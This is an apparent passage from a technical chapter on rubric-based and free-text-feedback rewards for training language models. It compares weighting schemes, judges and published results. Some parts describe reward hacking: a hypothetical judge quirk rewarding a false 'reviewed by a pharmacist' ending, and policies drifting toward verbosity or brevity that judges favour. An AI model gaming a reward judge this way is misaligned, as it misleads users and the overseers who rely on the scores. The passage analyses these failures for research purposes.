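| Total | 14 | 11 | 10 |

A wins by 11/14 to 10/14. If the developer raises the second weight from 3 to 5, B wins by 12/16 to 11/16, although the answers and the judge's verdicts have not changed. The two answers differ on only two criteria, so the result depends on whether advice about seeing a doctor matters more than avoiding a false claim. The developer makes that value judgement by setting the weights, and may not notice, because a 5 for medical caution looks reasonable on its own.

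### Setting the weights

One way to avoid such accidents is to decide first how whole answers should rank, then find weights that produce that ranking. OpenAI did something like this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an early use of written rules as a reward. In a simplified example where the request calls for a refusal, a short apology with a statement of inability gets 7, an answer loses a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and an answer with disallowed content gets 1. The researchers fitted a safety reward to rankings of this kind, using only statements about the answer as inputs. They then combined it with a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

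A developer could do the same by hand for the painkiller question. Suppose she wants every correct answer without a false claim to rank above every answer with one. The lowest-scoring answer of the first kind earns 5 for being correct, plus the weight for avoiding the false claim. B, which makes the false claim, earns 10. That weight therefore has to be more than 5, so the 4 in the table was too low.

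Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, published in October, build the priority into the formula. They divide the criteria into hard rules, which the judge scores 0 or 1, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. If an answer satisfies $h$ hard rules and its scores on the principles average $m$, its total is

$$S=h+\frac{m}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so it can't make up for a broken rule. If "correct on the combination" and "no false claim" are the hard rules, A scores at least 2 and B less than 2. But every hard rule counts the same. If the developer also makes the advice about doctors a hard rule, A and B each satisfy two of the three, and the more readable one scores higher. The developer still makes a value judgement when choosing which criteria are hard rules.

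### From scores to advantages

A rubric score can label pairs for DPO, but more often it serves directly as the reward in GRPO, which favours answers that score above their group's average. In a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer's score becomes an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a group contains two answers like A and two like B. With the original weights, they score 11, 11, 10 and 10 out of 14. The mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the A-type answers get an advantage of +1 and the B-type answers get −1. With the doctor's weight at 5, the signs swap, and training favours the B-type answers just as strongly. A false-claim weight of −40 would also give +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. So in a group like this, the weights affect only which type of answer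 scores higher.

Now suppose all four answers resemble B. Each scores 10, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy learns nothing about the false claim, even though the judge caught it in all four answers. Larger groups make this less likely but don't rule it out. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 16. If a policy writes B-type answers 95% of the time, a group of that size will contain only B-type answers 44% of the time.

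Some choices of formula don't matter, because only differences within a group do. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric scoring, subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. This gives A 7/10, B 6/10 and a blank answer 0, while the first formula gives the blank answer 4/14 for avoiding the false claim. Yet the two formulas produce identical advantages, since each is a linear function of the other. The exception is when scores are negative, because Autorubric raises them to 0. If all the answers in a group lose more in penalties than they earn, they tie, and the policy can't learn which was least bad.

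Ties are common because a short list of yes-or-no criteria allows few different totals. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that 140 of 488 pairs of answers tied on one benchmark and 115 of 444 on another. To reduce ties, they replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge assigns a 95% probability that one answer is readable and a 70% probability that another is, the answers earn 0.90 and 0.40 of the criterion's weight instead of both earning all of it.

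On the first benchmark, this got 408 pairs right, compared with about 382 expected from keeping the yes-or-no scores and breaking ties at random. On the second, it got 315 right, compared with about 312. So the judge's degree of confidence sometimes helps identify the better answer and sometimes just adds noise, which GRPO will treat as a real difference.

### Where the criteria come from

The criterion "contains a false claim" doesn't specify which claims are false. A judge that accepts the line about the stomach as true will give B 14 out of 14. A pharmacist who had seen the mistake before could instead write "says that paracetamol protects the stomach from ibuprofen", which even a weak judge could check. Much of a rubric's benefit to a weak judge comes from the knowledge its writer puts into it, so it matters who writes the criteria and what information they have when writing them.

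Experts are the obvious choice to write the criteria. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Few developers can pay for that on every training prompt, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write criteria from a reference answer. One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The reference answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and the rubric requires that figure. A judge can check for that number without medical knowledge. But if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric will reward answers that repeat the error.

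The published examples also show how easily a criterion can be given the wrong sign. One negative criterion describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection"), while another says what a good answer must avoid, yet both have a weight of −1. Read literally, the second would deduct a point from a good answer. In training, Gunjal and colleagues used positive weights for such items and aimed to phrase them all as things a good answer does.

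To compare sources, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Every policy below except the first was trained with GRPO.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Criteria by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
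| Criteria by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as criteria written by physicians, which cost more to produce. But the reference answer itself accounts for much of the improvement. Showing it to a judge that gives a single overall score yields 7.8 of the 12 points between the second row and the last. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the rubrics written without a reference as significantly better than the overall score with one, but the two results, 32.0% and 31.7%, are practically equal.

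Without a reference, the size of the model that writes the rubrics made little difference. Rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 31.9%, those by the 72-billion-parameter version 32.7%, and those by GPT-4o 34.2%.

A model can also write criteria by looking at bad answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways such answers could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and weighted each from 0 to 100. If this model were shown answer B and knew that the claim was false, it might well write a question about the stomach.

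On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints at once, a policy trained on criteria that a model wrote from sample answers met every constraint 75.3% of the time. A policy trained on criteria that the same model wrote from the instruction alone did so 72.8% of the time. The two policies tied on InFoBench, a similar benchmark.

However, such criteria may fit only the answers the model saw. If every sample answer meets a requirement, or every one misses it, comparing them won't reveal it. Liu and Wang therefore have their model write the rubric from the task alone, after reasoning about what the user wants and how an answer could look relevant and still fail. They compared its criteria with experts' criteria on 123 instruction-following prompts. About 48% of its criteria matched one of the experts', against 32% for the better of two models that had learned from contrasts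 between good and bad answers. It also covered slightly more of the experts' criteria. The comparison suits their method, because the experts also worked from the instruction alone. Even so, more than half of the model's criteria matched none of the experts'.

### Training the author of the criteria

RUBRIC-ARROW, from May 2026, trains both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it, using ordinary preference pairs. Both start from Qwen3-8B, with a short warm-up on existing rubrics and verdicts from GPT-5-mini. After that they take turns:

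- While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge scores both answers in a pair several times. A run on the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a run on the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the preferred answer's average.
- While the judge stays fixed, the writer produces several rubrics for the prompt. Each earns a reward if it leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition.

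The alternating stage raised average accuracy on ten sets of benchmark comparisons from 69.3% to 73.1%. Jiang and colleagues compare this with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, which they call the strongest rubric-based rival. But their own table also lists a method called RIFL at 71.7%, which reduces the lead from 3.0 percentage points to 1.4.

They also give an example of a rubric going wrong, on a question about the difference between birding and bird watching. RIFL generated several criteria about style, such as conciseness and a neutral tone. Its judge marked one answer as inaccurate, but that answer still scored higher because it met most of the other criteria. RUBRIC-ARROW generated fewer criteria, centred on correctness, and preferred the other answer. This is the same problem as in the painkiller example, but caused by the number of criteria rather than a badly chosen weight. Five minor style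 criteria with a weight of 1 each would add up to more than one factual criterion with a weight of 4.

Training the rubric writer on preference pairs can make its criteria worse with little change in benchmark accuracy. Liu and Wang, who also worked on RUBRIC-ARROW, rewarded their own rubric writer whenever its criteria led a fixed judge to prefer the right answer. After this training, the share of its criteria that matched an expert's fell from 48% to 39% on the same 123 prompts. General criteria such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as "write entirely in Spanish". The judge's accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 62.1%.

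They explain that a hard rule earns no reward when both answers obey it. If both answers are in Spanish, a criterion about Spanish can't separate them, while a graded criterion about accuracy nearly always can. The rubric becomes better at telling apart the two answers in the dataset but worse at describing the task. If it no longer requires Spanish, a policy later trained on it could drift into English without losing points. The results from their policies leave unclear how serious this risk is. From a starting average of 53.9 across several benchmarks, DPO reached 57.4 with the retrained rubric writer and 57.9 with the original, while GRPO reached 57.4 with the retrained writer and 56.6 with the original.

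### How reliably a judge ticks the boxes

A judge still gets many answers wrong when a judgement is split into small questions, even though each question should be easier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in most of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, disagreed with the majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones, mostly by giving credit where the majority gave none. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, disagreed on 8% of each.

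In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the correct verdicts came from teaching assistants who had marked students' answers to college chemistry questions on 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of their verdicts, and 80.7% after it had seen five marked examples. A much smaller and older model, fine-tuned on such verdicts, had reached 86.8%. A developer with a few thousand human verdicts on a stable set of criteria may therefore get better results by training a small judge than by prompting a large one.

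Reliability also depends on the type of criterion. In another of their tests, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked research reports by three AI systems on 931 criteria. They disagreed on about 15% of the criteria that called for lists or depth, and on 28% of those that called for critical analysis. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order but gave them very different scores. One system got 62% from Claude and 77% from Gemini, so a rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

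Rao and Callison-Burch ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the verdict on one can't influence the next, and they let the judge reply that it cannot tell. In a GRPO run with 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, this would take an average of 120 calls per prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues send the whole list at once, which takes less compute but allows one verdict to influence another. Viswanathan and colleagues have the judge rate each criterion 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, then average the ratings. Scoring their dataset this way took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs, while using five ratings took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

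Some criteria can be checked without a language model's opinion. Models are poor at counting, so when a program can check a requirement exactly, Viswanathan and colleagues have a model write a short one and average its result with the judge's rating. Each can offset the other's mistakes. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one candidate answer was gibberish in several languages. The program passed it, but the judge gave it 0 when using the checklist. The same judge also passed it when giving an overall score without a checklist.

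Liu and Wang's judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, decides when to run Python. One of their prompts asked for a recommendation that contained the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. Their judge counted the letters and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter judge that cannot run code, generated the same criterion but chose the wrong answer every time.

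On a set of pairs that tests such constraints, the tool-using judge reached 83.3% and Rubric-ARM 70.8%. The interpreter alone doesn't fully explain this result, because the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same tool but no training as a judge reached 70.7%. The advantage is also specific to this kind of task. On easy chat comparisons, two reasoning judges with 32 billion parameters and no tools reached 95.3%, ten points more than the tool-using judge.

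### Against an overall score or a reward model

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether the checklist itself helps. They had the same 72-billion-parameter judge label pairs for the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a checklist and once with a single overall score, averaging 25 ratings each time. They also tried two reward models trained on preference labels, Skywork and ArmoRM, and trained every policy with DPO. The first three benchmarks test explicit instructions, and the last two test general chat.

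| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The checklist beat the overall score on all five benchmarks, and training on the overall score left the policy slightly worse than before. This is strong evidence for asking specific questions, but the paper's title overstates the results in the table. Checklists did better than both reward models at following instructions, while Skywork did better at chat, by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Correcting for answer length reduces that gap to 4.4 points.

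This pattern makes sense because an instruction such as "three paragraphs, no jargon, mention the budget" is already most of a rubric. What makes a chat reply pleasant is harder to write down, but a reward model can learn some of it from many thousands of choices without anyone describing it. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn against using their checklists for safety, where the checklists predicted the preferred answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

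A trained rubric judge may narrow the gap in chat. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same starting policy with either RUBRIC-ARROW's scores or Skywork's as the reward. The resulting policies scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval (50.9% with RUBRIC-ARROW and 50.5% with Skywork), but after length correction the RUBRIC-ARROW policy led by 3.7 points. The Skywork model they used dates from 2024, and newer reward models are better.

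An untrained judge can do much worse with a rubric than without one. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the criteria and a small Gemini model applied them to each answer separately. Average accuracy was 42.1%, against 64.9% when the judge gave a verdict directly, without the rubric. On one set of pairs it fell to 26.4%, far below guessing, which suggests that many pairs tied and counted as errors. Accuracy rose to 71.3% when the judge used the rubric to compare both answers side by side, so the criteria were useful and the problem was turning them into separate scores.

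Gunjal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from training. They tried both adding up the weighted verdicts and having the judge read all the criteria before giving a single score from 1 to 10. The second method did better overall. On HealthBench it beat a 1–10 score given without the criteria by up to 31% in relative terms, but HealthBench answers are also graded against criteria, written by physicians, and the judge used in training did the grading. On a multiple-choice science test, which needs no judge, the gain was up to 7%. Using a fixed list of general criteria for all prompts worked less well than writing criteria for each prompt.

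If the judge combines the criteria into a score itself, nobody can see or change how much a false claim lowers that score. How much this matters depends on how often the weights affect the result. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls, the policy scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Weights can change the order of two answers only when each is better on a different criterion. If one answer is better on nearly everything, any sensible weights will rank it first. The average over a thousand prompts can therefore look the same with and without weights, even if the weights change the order of answers like A and B.

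Rubrics seem to help small judges most. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies using judges of different sizes. The policies scored between 22.0% and 25.4% without a rubric and between 25.0% and 27.9% with one. The largest gain, 4.7 points, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge. That judge was no smaller than the policy it trained, so the result is more direct evidence for using small judges than for using judges weaker than the policy.

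### What a list of criteria leaves out

The painkiller rubric gives A no credit for being short. B could run to three pages, with a history of both drugs and a table of doses, and still lose marks only for the false claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this weakness when they sorted 12,956 criteria from their training rubrics. Criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% of the weight depended on the answer being free of errors or unwanted material. Their formula gives credit for avoided faults, but none of the criteria in their data had a negative weight. HealthBench's clinician-written criteria are better balanced, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%.

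They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the starting policy. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost about one point each for relevance and factual correctness, and nearly three for conciseness.

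Models also gave the verdicts without a rubric, and no people checked which policy was better. But model judges tend to favor longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between lopsided criteria and worse answers is a correlation. They didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers would still get worse.

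Adding negative criteria is the natural remedy, but it is hard to do well. A writer can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria that a model had written, their policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. A judge may also miss a fault that the criteria cover. In a test on synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge recognised only 14% of the answers that the reference labels described as too long. For length, at least, a program that counts words would be more reliable.

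Viswanathan and colleagues ran into the problem early, when policies trained on their checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, without padding, and in a fitting tone, and gave it the maximum weight of 100. A general criterion like this covers some of what the specific ones miss. But to score it, the judge has to form much the same broad impression that the checklist was meant to replace.

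## Learning from free-text criticism

Suppose a pharmacist reads answer B to the painkiller question and writes, "Clear, but the claim about the stomach is wrong." If the developer records this as 6 out of 10, the training data no longer show which sentence is at fault, what is wrong with it, or that the fix is to delete that sentence and keep the rest. An accurate but rambling answer might also get a 6, although it needs cutting throughout.

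Reducing the pharmacist's criticism to a score also removes detail that would be useful in training. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a low score for B makes its correct lines less likely along with the false one. The policy can still learn which line causes the low scores, because the correct lines also appear in answers that score well, but it needs many samples to find the line the pharmacist had already identified.

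A rubric keeps some of these reasons, but only those its writer thought of in advance. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 survey, orders methods for training on comments by how much of the text they keep. The methods that keep the least reduce the text to a single score.

### Inferring a reward from praise and blame

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a reward by working out what each comment praised or criticised. In their game, one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing the values. A second player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds.

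The method assumes that each feature of an object, such as being a blue square, has a fixed weight $w$. A standard sentiment tool turns each message into a number $\zeta$ for how positive it is, and simple rules produce a vector $f$ that marks which features it concerns. "I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16 and concerns yellow objects. General praise concerns whatever the learner has just collected, and "Top left would have been better" concerns the objects in that corner. Linear regression then looks for weights that explain the sentiment:

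$$\zeta = f^\top w + \text{noise}$$

Every weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. After "The light-blue squares are high valued", with a sentiment of +13, the estimated weight for blue squares rises to 13 × 25/25.5, or about 12.7. If the first message is instead general praise with a sentiment of +17, after a round with equal numbers of blue squares and pink circles, both weights rise to about 16, and later messages are needed to distinguish them.

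Sumers and colleagues first recorded 104 pairs of people playing. They then had 148 other people each teach one of three artificial learners, and measured the average score as a share of the best possible:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain regression | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the recorded games | 35.0% |
| Regression with assumptions about how people talk | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

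Two added assumptions together nearly closed the gap with human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. One was that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", counts as praise, and the other was that features the teacher doesn't mention are worth less.

Applied to the pharmacist's comment, the regression would give clarity a positive weight and false claims a negative one. But the second assumption would also lower the weight of advice about seeing a doctor, because she didn't mention it. The neural network might mishandle her complaint, because it mishandled other negative descriptions, which were rare in the recorded games. The larger obstacle is that nobody has lists of synonyms for everything that can go wrong in a medical answer. The game had only nine kinds of object, so the researchers could match each one to such a list.

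### Training on a revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used a language model to interpret comments, so they needed no list of features. A person comments on the model's answer, and the model writes five new versions using the comment. A language model then picks the version that best follows the comment, and the developer fine-tunes the original model to write that version without seeing the comment. For answer B, the training target would ideally be the same page without the false line.

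They tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 5,000 comments on the most important shortcoming of each summary. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the revised summaries worked as well as or better than fine-tuning it on summaries the annotators wrote themselves. The best results came from combining comments with ordinary comparisons, by having the fine-tuned model write 64 summaries and a reward model trained on comparisons pick one. Human evaluators preferred these summaries to human-written ones about 50.8% of the time, which is roughly a tie.

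In 2023 the method needed a very large model. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%.

Choosing among the revisions was difficult as well. Evaluators preferred the language model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Imitation also copies whatever the chosen revision contains, so if the model replaces the line about the stomach with a different false claim, the policy learns the new claim.

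A follow-up, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (May 2026), makes the revision part of reinforcement learning. A judge gives each draft a reward and a comment, and the same policy then writes a second version given the comment. Training uses both versions so that the policy learns to write the improved answer without a comment.

### Penalising the words at fault

Another approach is to apply the penalty only to the words that the comment concerns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o write a comment on each answer and quote the phrases that most helped or harmed it. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do the same, and used it as the reward model. Each token in a praised phrase gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1, each token in a criticised phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. In its simplest form, the update is

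$$g=\sum_t \delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where each gradient points in the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely. In answer B, the words "protects the stomach" would get −1 each, and the correct advice would get +1 or 0. The full method uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also passes part of a penalty back to earlier tokens. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a word 20 tokens before the false claim gets about 36% of the blame.

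The table compares this method with other ways to train policies of the same size. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one, and the code column averages scores on four benchmarks.

| Training method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code solved | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
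| Text2Grad, phrases marked without a written comment | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

Text2Grad did best in every column, though the paper's text exaggerates some of the gains. The text gives a gain of 6.7 points of ROUGE-L over PPO, but the table shows 2.9. In the fourth row, where GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its reasons, the policy did worse than PPO on code and chat. So spreading the reward over individual words isn't enough without good labels, and writing the comment first seems to improve the labels.

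The labels were much better for code than for general questions. On code, the reward model penalised 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had criticised. On general questions it penalised only 22% of them, and GPT-4o had criticised fewer than half of the tokens it penalised. GPT-4o had test results when it commented on code, which probably made the faults easier to locate. A question about painkillers comes with no test results, so the reward model could easily miss the line about the stomach.

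Some criticism isn't about a specific phrase. In one example, GPT-4o faulted a summary for omitting a worry that a manuscript might be rejected, then marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the harmful phrases. The penalty also grows with the number of tokens, so a long, clumsy sentence can receive a larger penalty than a short, false one.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, need no marked phrases. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback, such as the error message from a program it wrote. The same model then goes over its answer with the feedback in view, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The change gives that token's advantage:

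$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback. Suppose the policy gave the word "protects" a 30% chance when it wrote answer B, but gives it 3% with the pharmacist's comment in its context. The advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. The comment barely changes the probabilities of words in the correct lines, so their advantages stay near zero.

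On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Larger models gained more, which fits the earlier finding that they make better use of comments. However, these comments were reliable because they came from running the code. A mistaken comment from a judge would also shift the probabilities, and training would then penalise correct words.

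### Writing the answer that earns the comment

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, try to do without a reward altogether. Their method works like this:

1. The policy answers many questions, and a judge comments on each answer.
2. The developer places each comment before its question and trains the policy to write the answer that received it. The policy thus learns to write B when the prompt begins with "Clear, but the claim about the stomach is wrong."
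3. To get a good answer, the developer puts praise in the same place, such as "Accurate and clear."
4. In further rounds, the policy writes answers under praise, the judge comments on them, and the policy trains on the new comments. If the judge criticises an answer written under praise, the policy learns to link that answer with the criticism.

Ideally, the trained policy follows this rule, where $c$ is the comment:

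$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and the judge calls A "accurate and clear" 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. With that praise in the prompt, the policy writes A 80% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. For GRPO, the same judge supplied scores instead of comments. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and three tests of general reasoning.

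| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first round only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, with further rounds | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The comment method ties with the best alternative in each column, since differences of 0.3 points mean little here. That is a respectable result for a new method, but a program can check maths answers, and GRPO might have done better with those exact checks than with GPT-5-nano's scores.

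The claim that the method needs no scores or filtering is too strong. Luo and colleagues discarded questions that the model always or never got right, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining question. They also used the judge's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

The policy learned what the comments meant. On one maths benchmark, it got 68.5% right when prompted with praise, but only 17.1% when prompted for an incoherent and incomplete answer. Casual comments in the style of an ordinary user also worked, giving 32.8% on maths compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

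But in the later rounds, the judge praised the policy's short answers for being concise, and training made the next answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length. A policy can therefore drift towards whatever the judge praises, even when training uses no reward.

### When a comment spreads too far

A comment on one answer can change the policy's other answers. After training on the pharmacist's comment, the policy might avoid mentioning the stomach at all, even to warn correctly that ibuprofen can irritate it.

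Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured this problem with 100 comments that each applied only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Their remedy, called C3PO, starts by having GPT-4 write prompts to which the comment applies, along with near misses that look related but should not be affected. For the pharmacist's comment, a near miss might be "Should I take ibuprofen with food?" They add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. The model answers all of these, and revises only the answers to which the comment applies. Training then minimises

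$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies})+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated})+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near misses})$$

The DPO term trains the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other two terms use supervised fine-tuning on the original answers, so that the model keeps giving them where the comment is irrelevant.

In the table, a higher number in the first column means the model followed the comment better than before. The second column shows how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same. Both columns have a maximum of 1.

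| Method | Follows the comment where it applies | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating revised answers, and original ones elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

DPO alone changed the model's behaviour more where the comment was irrelevant than where it applied. C3PO followed the comment somewhat less well than putting it in the prompt did, but greatly reduced the side effects. The evaluation is somewhat biased towards C3PO, because GPT-4 both decided where each comment applied and did most of the grading. A real user might disagree with GPT-4 about where a comment applies, and a single sentence often leaves this unclear.

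C3PO also needs a new dataset for each comment, with 960 near-miss prompts and 960 unrelated ones. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate small set of weights for each comment. They tested ten pairs of these sets and found that they could add the two sets in a pair together with almost no loss in performance. That is encouraging, but a chatbot's users might leave thousands of comments.

Some later methods keep the feedback as an input, so that a user can change it for each request. Luo and colleagues do this with comments. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) learns a separate reward for each quality that people describe in their own words, and gives the scores to a robot's policy as inputs, so a user can change the emphasis without retraining. This helps when preferences vary between requests, but each policy still uses the same weights for every request, so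 training on one comment could affect answers to other questions. Luo and colleagues did find that scores on an instruction-following test outside their training data rose slightly, from 36.8% to 39.0%. That rules out broad damage to instruction following, but doesn't test whether each comment affected only the answers it applied to.

### Is a single number needed?

With a single numerical score per answer, a developer can rank any two answers, average the opinions of several judges, and track progress during training. The score also settles trade-offs that written comments leave open, such as whether clarity can make up for a false statement.

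Luo and colleagues object that very different comments can get the same score, and that mixed or uncertain comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no natural score. They also argue that praise is easier to get on easy tasks, which distorts training on a mixture of tasks. This last objection is weaker against GRPO, which compares only answers to the same question.

Their method still seems to rely on a numerical reward. They prove that their ideal policy under praise is also the best policy for an ordinary reward with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives that praise. In the example above, A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and with $\beta=1$ the policy again gives A 80% of the time. The trade-off between clarity and truth now depends on how likely the judge is to praise each answer. The developer can choose which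 praise to ask for but, unlike with a rubric, she can't set how much a false line counts.

Comments have a clearer advantage when every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, because they can still identify the false line. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the policy to predict the critic's comments alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, so the policy can still learn from failed answers. Predicting comments seems to work poorly on its own. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to predict brief comments, its maths accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

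Part of the benefit may come from assigning credit to individual tokens, whatever the source of the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues also tested their method on science questions and tool use without written feedback, giving the model one of its own successful answers to the same question. Their method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and did better in seven of the ten comparisons. It still needed a score to identify the successful answers, so the experiment supports making better use of scores as much as replacing them.

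The comparisons so far support adding comments to scores more strongly than they support abandoning scores. They don't show what happens with a weak judge, because the comments in *Text2Grad* and in Luo and colleagues' experiments came from models more capable than the policies they trained. If the judge accepts the claim that paracetamol protects the stomach, every method here will favour B. Comments still make such a judge easier to audit than scores alone, because a person can look up whether a claim in a comment is true.

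## Training on the judge's reward and checking the result

An audit tests a judge on existing answers, but training searches for new answers that score higher. Suppose a judge is reliable except that it adds 1.0 to the reward of any answer ending in "reviewed by a pharmacist", even if no pharmacist has seen it. The reference policy ends one answer in 1,000 this way. An audit of 400 pairs has a 45% chance of containing no such answer, and one or two of them would barely change the agreement rate.

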